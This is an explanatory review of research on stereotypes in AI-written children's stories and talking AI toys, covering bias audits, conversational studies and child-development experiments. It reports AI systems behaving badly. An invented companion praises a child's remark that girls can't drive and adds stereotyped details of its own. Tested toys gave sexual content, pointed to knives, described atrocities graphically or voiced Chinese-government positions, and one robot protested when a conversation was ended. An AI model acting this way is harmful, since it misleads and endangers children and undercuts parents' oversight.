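Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a study that uses the term "benevolent bias" for polite or positive language that gets past bias filters. When a chatbot in the study played a 50-year-old African American woman, it talked about gospel music, tough love and natural hair care. The real people surveyed talked more about things like work, parenting, volunteering and their health.

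### What a guessing program can prove

Rooein and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict the parent's ethnicity from the story. Its input was a score for each word, which was higher if the word was frequent in that story but rare in others. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the stories and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the groups until every story had been tested. It was right 85% of the time, whereas always choosing the same ethnicity would have been right 17% of the time.

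The researchers treat this as a measure of implicit bias, but the characters' names gave the network easy clues. "Girl", "boy" and "child" were removed from the text, but the names were left in. Kofi was typical of stories for African-American families, and Mei and Ling were typical of those for Asian families. If a model wrote the same adventure for all six groups and changed only the hero's name, the network could still score 100%. An accuracy of 85% therefore proves that the parent's ethnicity changed the words of the story, but not that the change was a stereotype.

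Names can be harmful, though. Kofi is a Ghanaian name, and in Llama's stories for African-American families it appeared alongside Akua, Kwame and the word "Africa". Some African-American parents choose these names, but most African-American families have been in the United States for many generations. Stories that repeatedly place their children in Africa confuse African Americans with Africans.

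The result for religion, 43% accuracy against a baseline of 31%, is probably unusable. The study requested equal numbers of stories for six religions, so the baseline should have been 17%, as it was for ethnicity. In the published table of settings, the rows for Christian, Hindu and Muslim families are identical to those for parents, fathers and mothers. The percentages for the United States, Britain and Italy also imply 720 stories each instead of 135. Many stories seem to have acquired a religion or country that their requests didn't mention. The problem doesn't appear to affect the ethnicity results.

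*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could still identify the nationality a children's story was written for after the obvious clues were hidden. Five models wrote the stories, on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. With nothing hidden, the program identified the nationality almost perfectly in GPT-4o mini's stories, scoring 0.97 out of 1, where random guessing would score 0.005. The researchers then masked the words most closely tied to each nationality, such as names, foods and places. After they masked 11% of the vocabulary, the program did no better than chance. This figure ranged from 9% to 17% across the five models.

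This suggests that names and local details could explain much of the 85% too. But the program was trained only on complete stories, so its failure on masked ones shows which words it had relied on but doesn't prove that the remaining text was the same for every country. After masking, stories for the same nationality were still slightly more alike than stories for different ones.

### One plot for every country

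Much of the shared text that Bhatt and colleagues found in the masked stories was stock phrasing. "There lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. In stories for 58 of them, the child loved to play a sport, such as baseball for Americans, cricket for Indians and hockey for Canadians. The stories shared little text overall, however. Two of GPT-4o mini's masked stories on the same topic shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences, so this method can't show that whole plots were the same.

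In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) examined the plots of 11,800 stories by GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. They used prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The stories were not specifically for children. The hero usually lives in a small town or returns to one, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and puts things right by organising a community event. In a Ghanaian story, young people are too absorbed in their smartphones to remember the old dances, so the heroine holds a festival.

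Norwegian stories added fjords, forest spirits and heroines called Freya, a name now rare in Norway. Twenty of the 50 stories were titled "The Whispering Pines". Their plot is almost the opposite of Norway's best-known folk tales, in which the hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

The prompt may have caused some of this sameness, a possibility Rettberg and Wigers raise themselves. Asking for "a Norwegian story" invites a story about being Norwegian, whereas a parent in Oslo would more likely ask for one about a lost tooth. They also closely read the stories from only a few countries and sampled the rest. Still, the American stories had the same plot, with old trains in place of fjords, so nostalgia for tradition in this collection was not limited to stories about other countries.

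Stories can differ too much between groups and still be too alike if the scenery comes from the family's country but the plot could be set anywhere. A writer quoted in *Fabula* (2026), a study of AI writing tools, asked for a Muslim character and got a generic Muslim name, with nothing else added to the story. Adding more local scenery wouldn't have solved that problem.

### The same request in eight languages

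All the stories that Rooein's team kept were in English. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to eight languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili. The team gave three small open models a parent's nationality, religion and social class, and asked for a bedtime story for a six-year-old. The models wrote 349,920 stories.

The two larger models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, used more caring words in stories for girls in every language. Qwen's other gender differences were similar across most languages, but Llama's differences in English were very unlike those in several other languages, and sometimes the reverse. A company that built a companion on Llama and tested it only in English could therefore miss biases that appear in other languages.

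Spanish, Russian and Arabic mark gender in their grammar, which might be expected to widen the gap between stories for girls and boys. It did for Llama but not for Qwen.

Swahili-speaking families may not even get a story in their own language. A language-detection program recognised only 49% of the stories requested in Swahili as Swahili, and only 31% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. For most other languages, the overall figure was above 98%.

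Religion also affected the words in Llama 3.1's stories. Stories for Muslim families more often described the child with words like "obedient" and "diligent", while those for Christian families used more affectionate and playful words. Another language model extracted these descriptions from the stories. Two people found that the stories at least partly supported 86% of its extractions, but they used translation software for the languages they didn't know well.

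### Class, caste, disability and family type

Ouyang and colleagues provide some of the limited evidence on class in children's stories. In Qwen's stories, "market" and "diligent" were typical words for working-class families, and "creative" and "garden" were typical for wealthy ones. A model that follows this pattern praises working-class children for working hard and wealthy children for having ideas. However, every request stated a class, so the study can't show which version is closer to what a parent would get without mentioning it.

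A country's wealth can have a similar effect. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) found hardship in 47% of stories about places in sub-Saharan Africa and 20% of those about North America. About 99% of all the stories contained some joy. These were general stories from older models, and a request for a bedtime story would probably produce less hardship.

The best evidence on caste comes from stories on adult subjects. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. When asked for the characters' caste, the model heavily over-represented socially dominant castes. In birth stories from Uttar Pradesh, their share was 54 percentage points above their share of the population. The model also over-represented Hindus in all four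 states.

Asking for "a different story" improved the balance of castes in some places and overcorrected it in others. It did much less for the balance of religions. Seth and colleagues accept that a user can request a Muslim wedding, but argue that minorities should appear without users having to ask.

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) found that models writing social media posts idealised disabled people and left out the difficulties they face. The finding may not apply to children's stories, where a cheerful tone is normal for all characters.

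There is even less evidence on family type. Rooein's and Ouyang's teams compared mothers, fathers and "parents", but not households with two mothers, a step-parent or foster carers. All the weddings in Seth's study were between a man and a woman, so there is some reason to test what happens when a child with two fathers asks for a story about a family.

### Where cultural detail becomes a stereotype

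A mother might type, "We live in Chennai. Write a bedtime story for my son," and get a story that opens with a boy called Arun waking to the smell of his grandmother's filter coffee. Many families in Chennai drink filter coffee, so a parent could reasonably hope for this kind of detail.

*TALES* (2025), by Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, is a study of model-written stories set in India. One story called coffee "a staple in every South Indian household", and a reader objected that many people there prefer tea. The problem is the word "every", which turns one family's habit into a rule about millions of people.

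The story might then add jasmine, temple music and a classical dance group at Arun's school. Each of these exists in South India, so a parent checking facts might accept them all, but together they read like a description for tourists. One participant said of the stories in the study, "I would say the writer is not from India."

The most serious change would be to the plot. Suppose Arun wants to build a rocket, but his grandmother teaches him that honouring the family's traditions matters more. One such story could be good, but if Arun nearly always learns this lesson while a boy in Boston gets to launch his rocket, the goals that the stories encourage depend on the child's city. Only an audit that compared many endings for both cities could show this.

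Bhagat and colleagues asked 108 people from 71 places in India to read 540 AI-generated stories set where the readers lived. The readers marked at least one problem in 88% of the stories. That figure includes spelling mistakes and errors of logic, and only one person read each story, so it isn't a rate of stereotyping. When the researchers turned the problems into factual questions, the models answered 77% correctly in English. Many of the errors were therefore in details the models could get right when asked directly.

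*MirrorStories* (2024) used language models to write 1,500 short stories personalised to a reader's name, age, gender, ethnicity and interests. Twenty-six judges from varied backgrounds found them more engaging than generic stories written by either people or models. This makes personalised stories attractive for families who rarely appear in printed books. But the stories changed several personal details at once, so the judges may have been responding to a favourite hobby more than to ethnicity. Rooein and colleagues also calculated that only 17% of these stories were easy enough for readers under 18, which makes them weak evidence about bedtime stories.

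Rooein's team accepts that personalisation can make stories more engaging, but warns that it can also narrow what children see. The warning is best supported when a parent gives only a broad label, because the model then has to fill in nearly everything else. When the label was "Middle-Eastern", the models set the story in a desert three times out of four. A request that mentions the child's street, best friend and fear of the dark leaves less to fill in, and bases the story on details about the child rather than an ethnic group.

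## How live conversation adds to the risk

A parent who types a request gets one finished story, but a child talking with an AI companion makes a new request every few seconds, and each one can change where the story goes.

At every turn, the companion's software sends the language model the developer's standing instructions and the recent transcript, because the model doesn't remember the conversation by itself. The transcript includes the model's own replies, so details it invented earlier become part of the story it has to continue. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of calling an inventor "he" at the first mention. Characters in human stories rarely change sex halfway through, so once the model has written "he", the chance of another "he" at the next mention is close to 100%, and that early choice can last for the whole session.

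The child's words stay in the transcript too, so the stories depend partly on the child. An audit with one request per story measures only what a model does before any child has spoken. Averages can also hide differences between children. If half of a toy's owners steer it towards stories in which nine out of ten heroes are boys, and the other half towards stories in which nine out of ten are girls, the heroes are balanced overall, but no child hears a balanced set of stories. Families would be unlikely to find out, since no adult reads the replies first and each child hears different ones.

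### When the child supplies the stereotype

In this invented example, a companion is telling a five-year-old a story about Mia and Ben, who have found a fire engine with the keys inside. It asks who should drive. "Ben," says the child. "Girls can't drive fire engines." The companion calls this a great idea and says that Ben climbs behind the wheel while Mia stays at the station to make sandwiches. It asks how Mia feels about that. "Happy," says the child, "because she likes cooking." The companion then has Mia bake Ben a cake shaped like a fire engine.

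The child said that Ben drives and that girls can't. The companion could have accepted the first claim without the second, but it praised both. It also introduced the sandwiches, and its question then led the child to explain why Mia belonged in the kitchen. Mia's love of cooking is now an established fact that a coherent story should respect. A content filter would not block any of these replies.

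Both parts of this example are plausible. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* found that young children's speech already contains gender stereotypes, and some companions, such as Mathemyths, are designed to praise children's ideas.

### Who leads in Tinker Tales

In Tinker Tales, a child builds a story on a board with four stages. At each stage, the child picks tokens for a place, an object and an emotion and scans them with a phone. The AI writes a short draft, asks the child about it, and rewrites it to include the answers. Choi and colleagues tested it in the homes of ten children aged six to eight. A session lasted about 32 minutes and had about 53 turns.

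There are seven tokens of each kind. Even if a child never reuses a token, there are (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)³, or about 593 million, ways to fill the four stages before any conversation takes place. No publisher could read all the resulting stories in advance.

Each child tried two conversation designs. In one, the AI asked specific questions about events, reasons and feelings. In the other, it only invited the child to add something. The wording greatly affected how often children contributed.

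| What the AI asked about | Replies that added to the story |
|---|---|
| Why the characters did something | 100% |
| What else they might do | 90% |
| How they felt | 62% |
| Whether the child wanted to add anything | 37% |

When a child did contribute an idea, the AI worked all of it into the story 90% of the time and part of it the other 10%, so it would probably have included Sarah's black mermaid.

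These figures suggest that the type of question affects whether a story's stereotypes come from the model or the child. After a vague invitation, children added nothing 63% of the time, so the model's draft stood, along with any stereotype in it. Specific questions drew out more of the child's ideas, and nearly all of those ideas went into the story. "Why" questions, by contrast, ask the child to justify something already in the story. If a girl stays home in the draft, asking why invites the child to think of a reason. However, Choi and colleagues did not look for stereotypes, so it is unknown whether their AI would have accepted a stereotyped remark about girls as readily as other ideas. The percentages are also rough because the study included only ten children.

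Children made the big decisions in the Tinker Tales stories, but the AI did most of the talking, at about 32 words a turn to the child's 15. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". In Tinker Tales, children contributed about 32% of the words. Word count is a crude measure of control, since a child can redirect a whole scene in a few words, but the AI's longer turns give it more room to add details that nobody asked for.

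One published exchange shows this happening. Three animals meet a sleeping dragon in a cave, and the child decides that the rabbit will scream, the lion is frightened and the bear wants to be friends with the dragon. The AI's new version includes all of this. It also calls both the lion and the bear "he", although the child used no pronoun for either in that exchange. (The child may have called them "he" earlier in the session.)

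The children did object to some details. One told the AI, "I didn't say soda," and another insisted that a turtle was a baby turtle, not a kid turtle. So children can catch a companion's mistakes when those clash with their own idea of the story, but a child who already assumes that bears are boys has no reason to object when the companion makes a bear male.

### Children who design their own toy

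In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) gave children more control. At five American elementary schools, 76 children aged seven to nine each brought in a favourite toy and designed a talking version of it on a computer. They chose its job, its personality and what it should never do, then chatted with it. The replies came from Llama 3.2 3B, the small model whose hidden states the Peradeniya team examined.

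Some 58% of the children said their toys must not be rude, which included swearing, meanness and bullying. These are sensible rules, but they would not stop a toy from politely repeating a gender stereotype, such as by saying that Mia would rather bake.

Children kept designing their toys after the chat began. In the conversations the team analysed, 27 of the 68 children stated new facts about themselves or the toy, such as its name, its favourite colours or its sister. One child told the toy, "my name is Isabella your name is Mia", then came back the next day and asked for its name, which it gave correctly. At least 13 children checked in this way, within 20 turns, whether the toy had retained something they had told it.

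The researchers also found 58 episodes in which a toy did not behave as the child expected. In 36 of them, the toy forgot or contradicted something about its character or the earlier conversation, and in 34 of those the child corrected it, usually by restating the fact. Children changed the toy's settings and tested it again after only three of the 58 episodes. They mostly shaped their toys through conversation, which no adult reviews.

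Children and developers both want a toy that stays in character, but that consistency makes bias harder to reduce. A toy that reliably keeps its sister's name the same from one story to the next will also keep biased details, such as a rule that she isn't allowed on adventures.

The toys also led the conversation at times. One child had given a toy shark a job at the Krusty Krab, the restaurant in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When the shark mentioned working there with Mr Krabs, the child asked for a burger, then asked where Mr Krabs was, and then whether the shark was off work. A detail from the model can set the topic for the next several turns. If the model's reply had included a waitress worried about her hair, the child might have asked about that instead.

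Some encouraging evidence suggests that a toy can disagree with a child. Nineteen of the 68 children tested their toys with a false statement. One said twice that the Very Hungry Caterpillar ate two pears on Wednesday, and both times the toy replied that it was Tuesday. But that toy could draw on the text of the book, which gives the correct day. No such text determines who drives the fire engine, because that is up to the child. To respond well, a model has to let Ben drive while treating "girls can't" as a claim about real people.

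Xiao and colleagues ran a teacher-led workshop in which children learned to test AI. On one day, the teachers could have the software add deliberate factual errors. Children playing alone at home might challenge a toy less often.

### Tests of toys on sale

Commercial toys have been tested mostly for dangerous or sexual content. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, first included AI toys in its annual safety report in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues), and it tested seven for the November 2026 edition. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous household items. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as three,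 and it had also failed the year before.

A tester who asked each toy only one question could have missed what PIRG found. The finding also matters for stereotypes, because it shows that a toy's behaviour in the first few minutes is a poor guide to its behaviour later.

One possible cause is that the standing instructions make up a shrinking share of the model's input. A session as long as those in Tinker Tales adds roughly 1,250 words of talk, so 300 words of instructions would be about a fifth of the total by the end. A model may still give the instructions extra weight, but evidently not always enough, since the Mathemyths team had to keep repeating theirs. The model's own earlier replies may also matter, since a mildly unsuitable answer makes a worse one more likely to follow.

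Toys don't have to get worse as conversations run longer. FoloToy's Kumma bear did so badly in 2025 that the company suspended sales, but in the 2026 tests it cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. PIRG also reported that the Miko 3 robot was less likely than before to protest when a tester ended a conversation (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*).

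NBC News tested a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, which its maker advertised for "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" from age three. The cat described historical atrocities, including sexual violence, in graphic detail, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. Other toys in NBC's tests switched from English to Mandarin without warning.

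Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to take the cat off their websites. More than 155 organisations and experts then wrote to Amazon and eBay on November 23, asking them to stop selling chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. By December 3, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands and said sellers of AI toys needed its approval in advance. eBay followed a day later. According to a statement from the campaign group Fairplay (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*), eBay's removal applies worldwide, while Amazon's covers only the United States and Canada.

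Amazon removed Miko's toys along with Alilo's, although PIRG had seen improvement in one and repeated failure in the other. Removing both may be reasonable caution for three-year-olds, but it gives manufacturers little reason to do better in the next test. It also does nothing about toys that families already own. The coalition had asked both retailers to warn those families and offer refunds.

### A toy with a position on Taiwan

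Some toys give political answers that few families would expect. When testers asked a toy called Miiloo about Taiwan, it replied that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China", according to The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. It also scolded a tester for a question that mocked President Xi Jinping. Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti* describes a plush toy that lowered its voice and gave NBC News the same answer about Taiwan. That plush toy was among the top inexpensive results in an Amazon search for children's AI toys.

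Both statements match the Chinese government's position. The Hastings Center suggests that the language model is responsible, since some toys of this kind run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. If so, the slant probably comes more from deliberate post-training than from old stories. A parent who tested the toy with a bedtime story would probably not notice the slant, because it appears only when a child raises the subject.

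China Media Project examined test data from another toy, a talking version of the cartoon cat Talking Tom. Testers had repeatedly told several models that Xi was autocratic and recorded their responses, which varied. Some used the Communist Party's own phrases. The tests show that a toy company can repeatedly check how different models handle a loaded remark. The same method would work for a child's remark about what girls can't do.

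### Two kinds of test that don't meet

Product testers hold long conversations but look mainly for danger. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found more than a quarter of AI toys' replies unsuitable for children in January 2026, including replies about drugs, sex and risky activities. A story in which every girl stays at home would not count as unsuitable in this kind of test.

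Bias audits such as *Once Upon a Bias* check for that kind of story, but only in response to a single written request. The two studies with real conversations, Tinker Tales and the toy-design workshop, measured how children contribute to stories and test toys, but not what different characters got to do. None of this work shows whether a companion's stereotypes grow, fade or stay the same over a half-hour conversation with a child.

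Researchers could extend matched prompts to whole conversations to test whether a child's stereotype affects the rest of the story. In one version, the child says that Ben should drive "because girls can't", and in the other, "because it's his turn". Ben drives in both, so if Mia ends up in the kitchen more often in the first version, the child's stereotype is the likely reason. Researchers would repeat each version many times and count only the details that the model added. Comparing the difference between versions after five turns and after fifty would show whether it grows.

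The child's side of the conversation is hard to supply in a test, because a fixed script soon stops making sense when the story changes. Choi and colleagues tested an early version of Tinker Tales with an AI system playing the child, which would solve that problem with little effort. But the simulated child would have its own stereotypes from training, and checking whether it talks like a six-year-old would require transcripts of real children.

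## What children learn from stories and talking machines

An audit can show that a product's stories are biased, but not that they harm the children who hear them. The claim of harm depends on several further assumptions, and researchers have tested some of these much better than others.

| What has to be true | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Children pick up stereotypes from stories | Several experiments, with stories written by people |
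| The effect lasts, or builds up with repetition | A few follow-ups, nearly all with stories meant to counter stereotypes |
| It changes what children want or do | Mixed results |
| It also happens when the storyteller is a machine | One small experiment with cartoon robots |
| It happens with biases as weak as those in many AI stories | No experiments |

### Two short stories about maths

*Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez et al., 2022) is the most direct test of whether children pick up stereotypes from stories. At a science centre in the Pacific Northwest, a researcher read two short stories aloud to each of 336 children aged 6 to 11. Each story followed a boy and a girl from childhood to their adult careers.

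In the stereotyped version, the boys loved maths and took jobs such as maths professor, while the girls loved reading and took jobs such as writer. The reversed version only swapped the boys and girls. The neutral version replaced maths and reading with swimming and tennis.

Straight after the stories, the children took a reaction-time test called the Implicit Association Test. They sorted cartoon pictures of boys and girls, along with spoken words such as "addition" and "books", by pressing one of two buttons. For 40 pictures and words, boys shared one button with maths and girls shared the other with reading. For another 40, the pairings were reversed. A child who associates maths with boys should find the first pairing easier and respond faster.

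The score is roughly:

(average time when girls share a button with maths − average time when boys do) ÷ how much the child's times vary

Suppose a child takes an average of 1.2 seconds to respond when girls and maths share a button and 1.1 seconds when boys and maths do, and her times have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. Her score is (1.2 − 1.1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. A score of zero would mean no association either way.

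| Stories heard | Average score | Association between maths and boys |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 0.20 | Yes |
| Neutral | 0.10 | Yes |
| Reversed | 0.02 | None detected |

The gap between the stereotyped and reversed groups was 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen child from the stereotyped group would outscore one from the reversed group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the stories made no difference. Block and colleagues assigned children to the two groups at random, so this is good evidence that the stories caused the gap.

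It doesn't show which stories had an effect, though. The stereotyped stories may have strengthened the association, the reversed ones may have weakened it, or both. To judge harm, we need to know whether stereotyped stories make children more biased than they already were, which depends on the comparison with the neutral group.

Children in the stereotyped group scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than those in the neutral group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). But Block and colleagues tested the neutral group a few months later and did not assign children to it at random. They used the same place and research assistants, and the groups were similar in age, gender and ethnicity, but something else could have changed in those months. With a result this close to the usual 0.05 cut-off, even a small difference between the groups would matter. The reversed stories lowered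 scores by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the neutral ones, which was not significant.

Earlier research gives some reason to doubt the increase. Block and colleagues cite an experiment in which six-year-olds coloured in a picture of a child solving a maths problem. Girls who coloured in a successful girl showed a weaker association between maths and boys, but colouring in a successful boy did not strengthen the association.

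The stories had a statistically significant effect on the younger half of the children, those under about eight years and ten months, but not on the older half. The difference between the two halves was not itself significant, so the study doesn't establish that younger children are more impressionable.

A girl may also pair boys with maths quickly without believing that boys are better at it, because she has just heard about two boys who were good at maths or because she knows that other people think this way. Block and colleagues reply that such associations can affect behaviour even in people who reject the stereotype, and they cite studies in which girls with stronger associations did worse at maths. Those studies don't show that a change produced by two stories would have the same effect.

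### New stereotypes from invented words

In *The effects of gendered information in stories on preschool children's development*, Seitz, Lenhart and Rübsam (2020) invented activities and objects, such as "bilago" and "mimoja", so that children would have no stereotypes about them before hearing the stories.

Researchers read 28 stories of about 120 words each to 40 children aged three to six in southern Germany. In some, the hero had a boy's or a girl's name and the rest of the story was neutral. In others, the hero had a made-up name such as Zure, but the story included details that children in a pilot study had linked to boys or girls. After each story, the child pointed to a picture to show whether the new thing in the story was for boys, for girls or for both.

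The researchers scored these answers from −1 (for girls) to +1 (for boys). Changing a hero from a girl to a boy moved the average score by 0.51, while changing only the background details moved it by 0.18. About four months later, the same children heard stories with both kinds of clue. The hero's gender again mattered more, but details that clashed with it weakened its effect.

So young children can form a new gender association because a boy or a girl did something in a story, even if nobody in the story says who the activity is for. The size of the effect is less certain because the researchers asked the same question after every story. A child who didn't know what a bilago was may have used the hero's gender as the only clue available.

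King, Scott and colleagues (2020) also found that hearing about one child can reduce children's stereotyping about as much as hearing a claim about a whole group. They showed 373 children aged four to seven videos that contradicted stereotypes about toys, either with a general claim such as "boys like dolls" or with a claim about one child, such as "this kid likes dolls". Afterwards, the children made fewer stereotyped guesses about what other children would like to play with. If stereotyped messages work in the same way, a companion that never says "girls can't" could still teach the idea through its characters, but King and colleagues tested only messages that went against stereotypes.

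### How long the effects last

*Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?*, a short review by Abad and Pruden (2013), covers experiments with books in which girls and boys do things usually associated with the other gender. The results are encouraging, but most researchers measured the effects immediately after the reading. In one of the few studies with a follow-up, preschoolers' stereotyped thinking fell at first, but the reduction had disappeared a week later. Abad and Pruden knew of no study that had tested for lasting change.

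Later evidence is a little better. *Boys and girls can play* (Segura-Nebot, de Lemus and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies using stories that went against stereotypes. The children became more willing to say that toys and jobs were suitable for both genders, and in the last study, with 232 participants, the effects were still present after two weeks. But the programme combined stories with discussion, and the stories might have had less effect by themselves. A child who listens alone to a talking toy gets no discussion unless the toy provides it.

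Results for older children are less encouraging. PsyPost's *Teens who frequently watch girlboss content exhibit lower professional sexism* (2023) describes a study that followed adolescents for four months. Those who watched more series and social media content about successful women held less sexist views about work at the start, but their viewing did not affect their views four months later. Less sexist teenagers may simply choose this content. The researchers suggested that it might have more effect on younger children.

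These follow-ups all concern material that opposes stereotypes. The effects of stories that support stereotypes might last longer, because the rest of a child's surroundings often repeats the same message. They might also be smaller, because a child who already links maths with boys has less to learn from another story about a boy who loves maths.

A single story's effect also doesn't need to last long if the child hears another story the next night. Abad and Pruden describe a study that comes closer to this repeated exposure. For a school year, some first graders used reading textbooks with stereotyped characters, while others used gender-fair ones. The children with the gender-fair books judged more activities, such as baking a cake or playing in mud, suitable for both boys and girls. This was a natural experiment, in which the researchers did not assign the books, so the two groups may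 have differed in other ways. Even so, it is probably the best evidence here that the effects of ordinary bias in children's reading accumulate.

In another study in the review, first and fourth graders listened to two books and retold the stories. Some children changed details to fit gender stereotypes and kept doing so after the researcher corrected them. Other researchers have found that children remember stories that break stereotypes better, perhaps because they are unusual. In one study, 32 preschoolers preferred the stories that fitted stereotypes but remembered more of those that didn't.

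### From beliefs to choices

A changed association would matter most if it affected what children do or how they see themselves. Block and colleagues tested this by having the children sort maths and reading words along with words for "me" and "other", and by asking them how much they liked maths and how good they were at it. The stories had no significant effect on either measure.

This result doesn't rule out an effect. Two stories may be too few to change a child's view of herself, and the "me" test always came after the longer test about boys and girls. The setting may also have hidden a change, because families who visit a science centre probably like science more than most. On average, both boys and girls there already identified more with maths than with reading.

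Studies have also found changes in children's play and career plans. In one experiment in Abad and Pruden's review, children aged two to five heard a story about a child of their own sex playing with a toy usually associated with the other sex, such as a girl with a dump truck. They then played more with toys of that kind. In Zimbabwe, girls in grades four to seven spent a year reading about women in non-traditional careers, and over 73% changed their career plans from traditional to non-traditional.

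Yet many of the Zimbabwean girls still believed that some household tasks were only for women or only for men. Abad and Pruden conclude that the effects of a story may be limited to the particular jobs or activities it shows. If so, a companion whose inventors are always boys might discourage a girl from inventing without changing what she thinks about girls in general.

Girls also seem to respond more than boys. In several of the studies in the review, stereotype-breaking books changed girls' play or beliefs but not boys'. Similarly, when Seitz and colleagues used invented activities, girls were more willing to try an activity after a story about a girl than after one about a boy, but for boys the difference was not significant. The study included only 16 boys, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

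### When the storyteller is a machine

In *Gendered Robots Can Change Children’s Gender Stereotyping*, Song-Nichols and Young (2020) tested whether children learn stereotypes from robots. They showed 45 children aged six to eight a roughly 90-second cartoon featuring three female robots. About half the children saw a house cleaner, a nurse and a secretary who liked things like baking cookies and knitting. The rest saw a truck driver, a construction worker and a scientist who liked things like fixing cars.

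Before and after the cartoon, the children answered 36 questions about whether only men, only women or both should do various jobs and activities, such as plumbing. The share of stereotyped answers rose from 46% to 52% among those who saw the stereotyped robots and fell from 46% to 41% among the others. Each change is about two answers out of 36.

The two groups' answers still shifted in different directions when the researchers left out either the jobs and activities shown in the cartoon or the questions about robots. So the children applied what they saw to people and to other jobs, which goes against Abad and Pruden's suggestion that the effects stay narrow. But the children answered within minutes of watching the cartoon, and the statistical support was weaker without the items it showed (p = 0.026).

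The rise is also less certain than the difference between the groups. No group watched neutral robots, so answering the same questions twice could have caused some of the rise. The paper reports that the odds of a stereotyped answer rose by a factor of 1.45, with a 95% range of 1.37 to 1.87, but the lower end is probably a misprint, because a range calculated in the usual way would start at about 1.12.

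The robots in this experiment were cartoon characters that could not hear or answer the children. Song-Nichols and Young accept that any cartoon character with an obvious gender might have had the same effect. A real companion could have more influence because it talks with the child, or less because the child can argue with it.

### Whether children believe what a machine tells them

In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven play a word game over video with either a robot or a woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for an unfamiliar object, and then the child chose. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

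In the first round, 62% of the children with the robot and 61% of those with the woman accepted the suggestion, though they knew almost nothing about their partner. Random guessing would have given 33%. Most children still followed their partner after one mistake, but by the last round no more than a quarter of any group did. Older children were more sceptical than younger ones throughout.

The children could lose trust in their partner because they were shown when it was wrong. After every wrong answer, a buzzer sounded, a red cross appeared and the researcher explained the mistake. A stereotyped story, such as one in which a girl stays at home to bake, has no wrong answer to point out in this way. Flanagan and colleagues' study therefore gives little reason to expect that children will become sceptical of a companion's stereotypes. Preschoolers, who are a main market for talking toys, are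 also close in age to the most trusting children in the study.

Children may also think that a chatbot knows a lot. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 children aged five and six made up stories with Fluffo (a cartoon red panda that ran on GPT-4), with a parent, and then with both together. Afterwards, the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about what each partner could do. On five questions about knowing and learning, Fluffo averaged 4.4 and parents 4.9. These beliefs may affect trust, since Flanagan and colleagues found that children who thought the robot knew the answers to many questions were more likely to trust it.

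The children liked Fluffo too. Of the 19 who named a favourite session, eight chose Fluffo alone, seven chose Fluffo with a parent and four chose the parent alone. But only two of the 23 children had used a chatbot before, so some of the appeal may have been novelty.

Kim and colleagues also recorded activity in the front of the brain. In one area involved in thinking about other minds, children who believed more strongly that Fluffo could see and hear had more activity when alone with it, and less when a parent joined in. The researchers suggest that a parent may help a child make sense of the chatbot. That is plausible, but the session with both the parent and Fluffo always came last, after the children had practiced with Fluffo. The study also can't show whether a parent in the room protects a child from stereotypes, because nobody measured them and a researcher checked each of Fluffo's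 replies before the children heard it.

Children who call a chatbot trustworthy do not always believe what it says. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) studied 115 learners aged 8 to 18 who built their own chatbots. Some of the younger learners built chatbots to give wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. To find out whether a child has accepted a stereotype, researchers need to ask about the stereotype as well as the child's trust in the machine.

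### Experiments with adults

Studies of adults have tested more directly whether people believe stereotypes from AI. In *Stereo-Typing*, Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 990 people in which a chatbot repeated the false stereotype that men are better than women at maths. Women believed the stereotype more when an animation made the chatbot appear to be typing.

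The group's larger paper, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, reports four experiments with 2,774 American adults. Lifelike chatbot features increased belief in the maths stereotype among politically conservative women, but not among liberal women or conservative men. In the last experiment, the chatbot instead repeated a gender stereotype that liberals are more inclined to believe, and the researchers found an indirect effect on liberal women.

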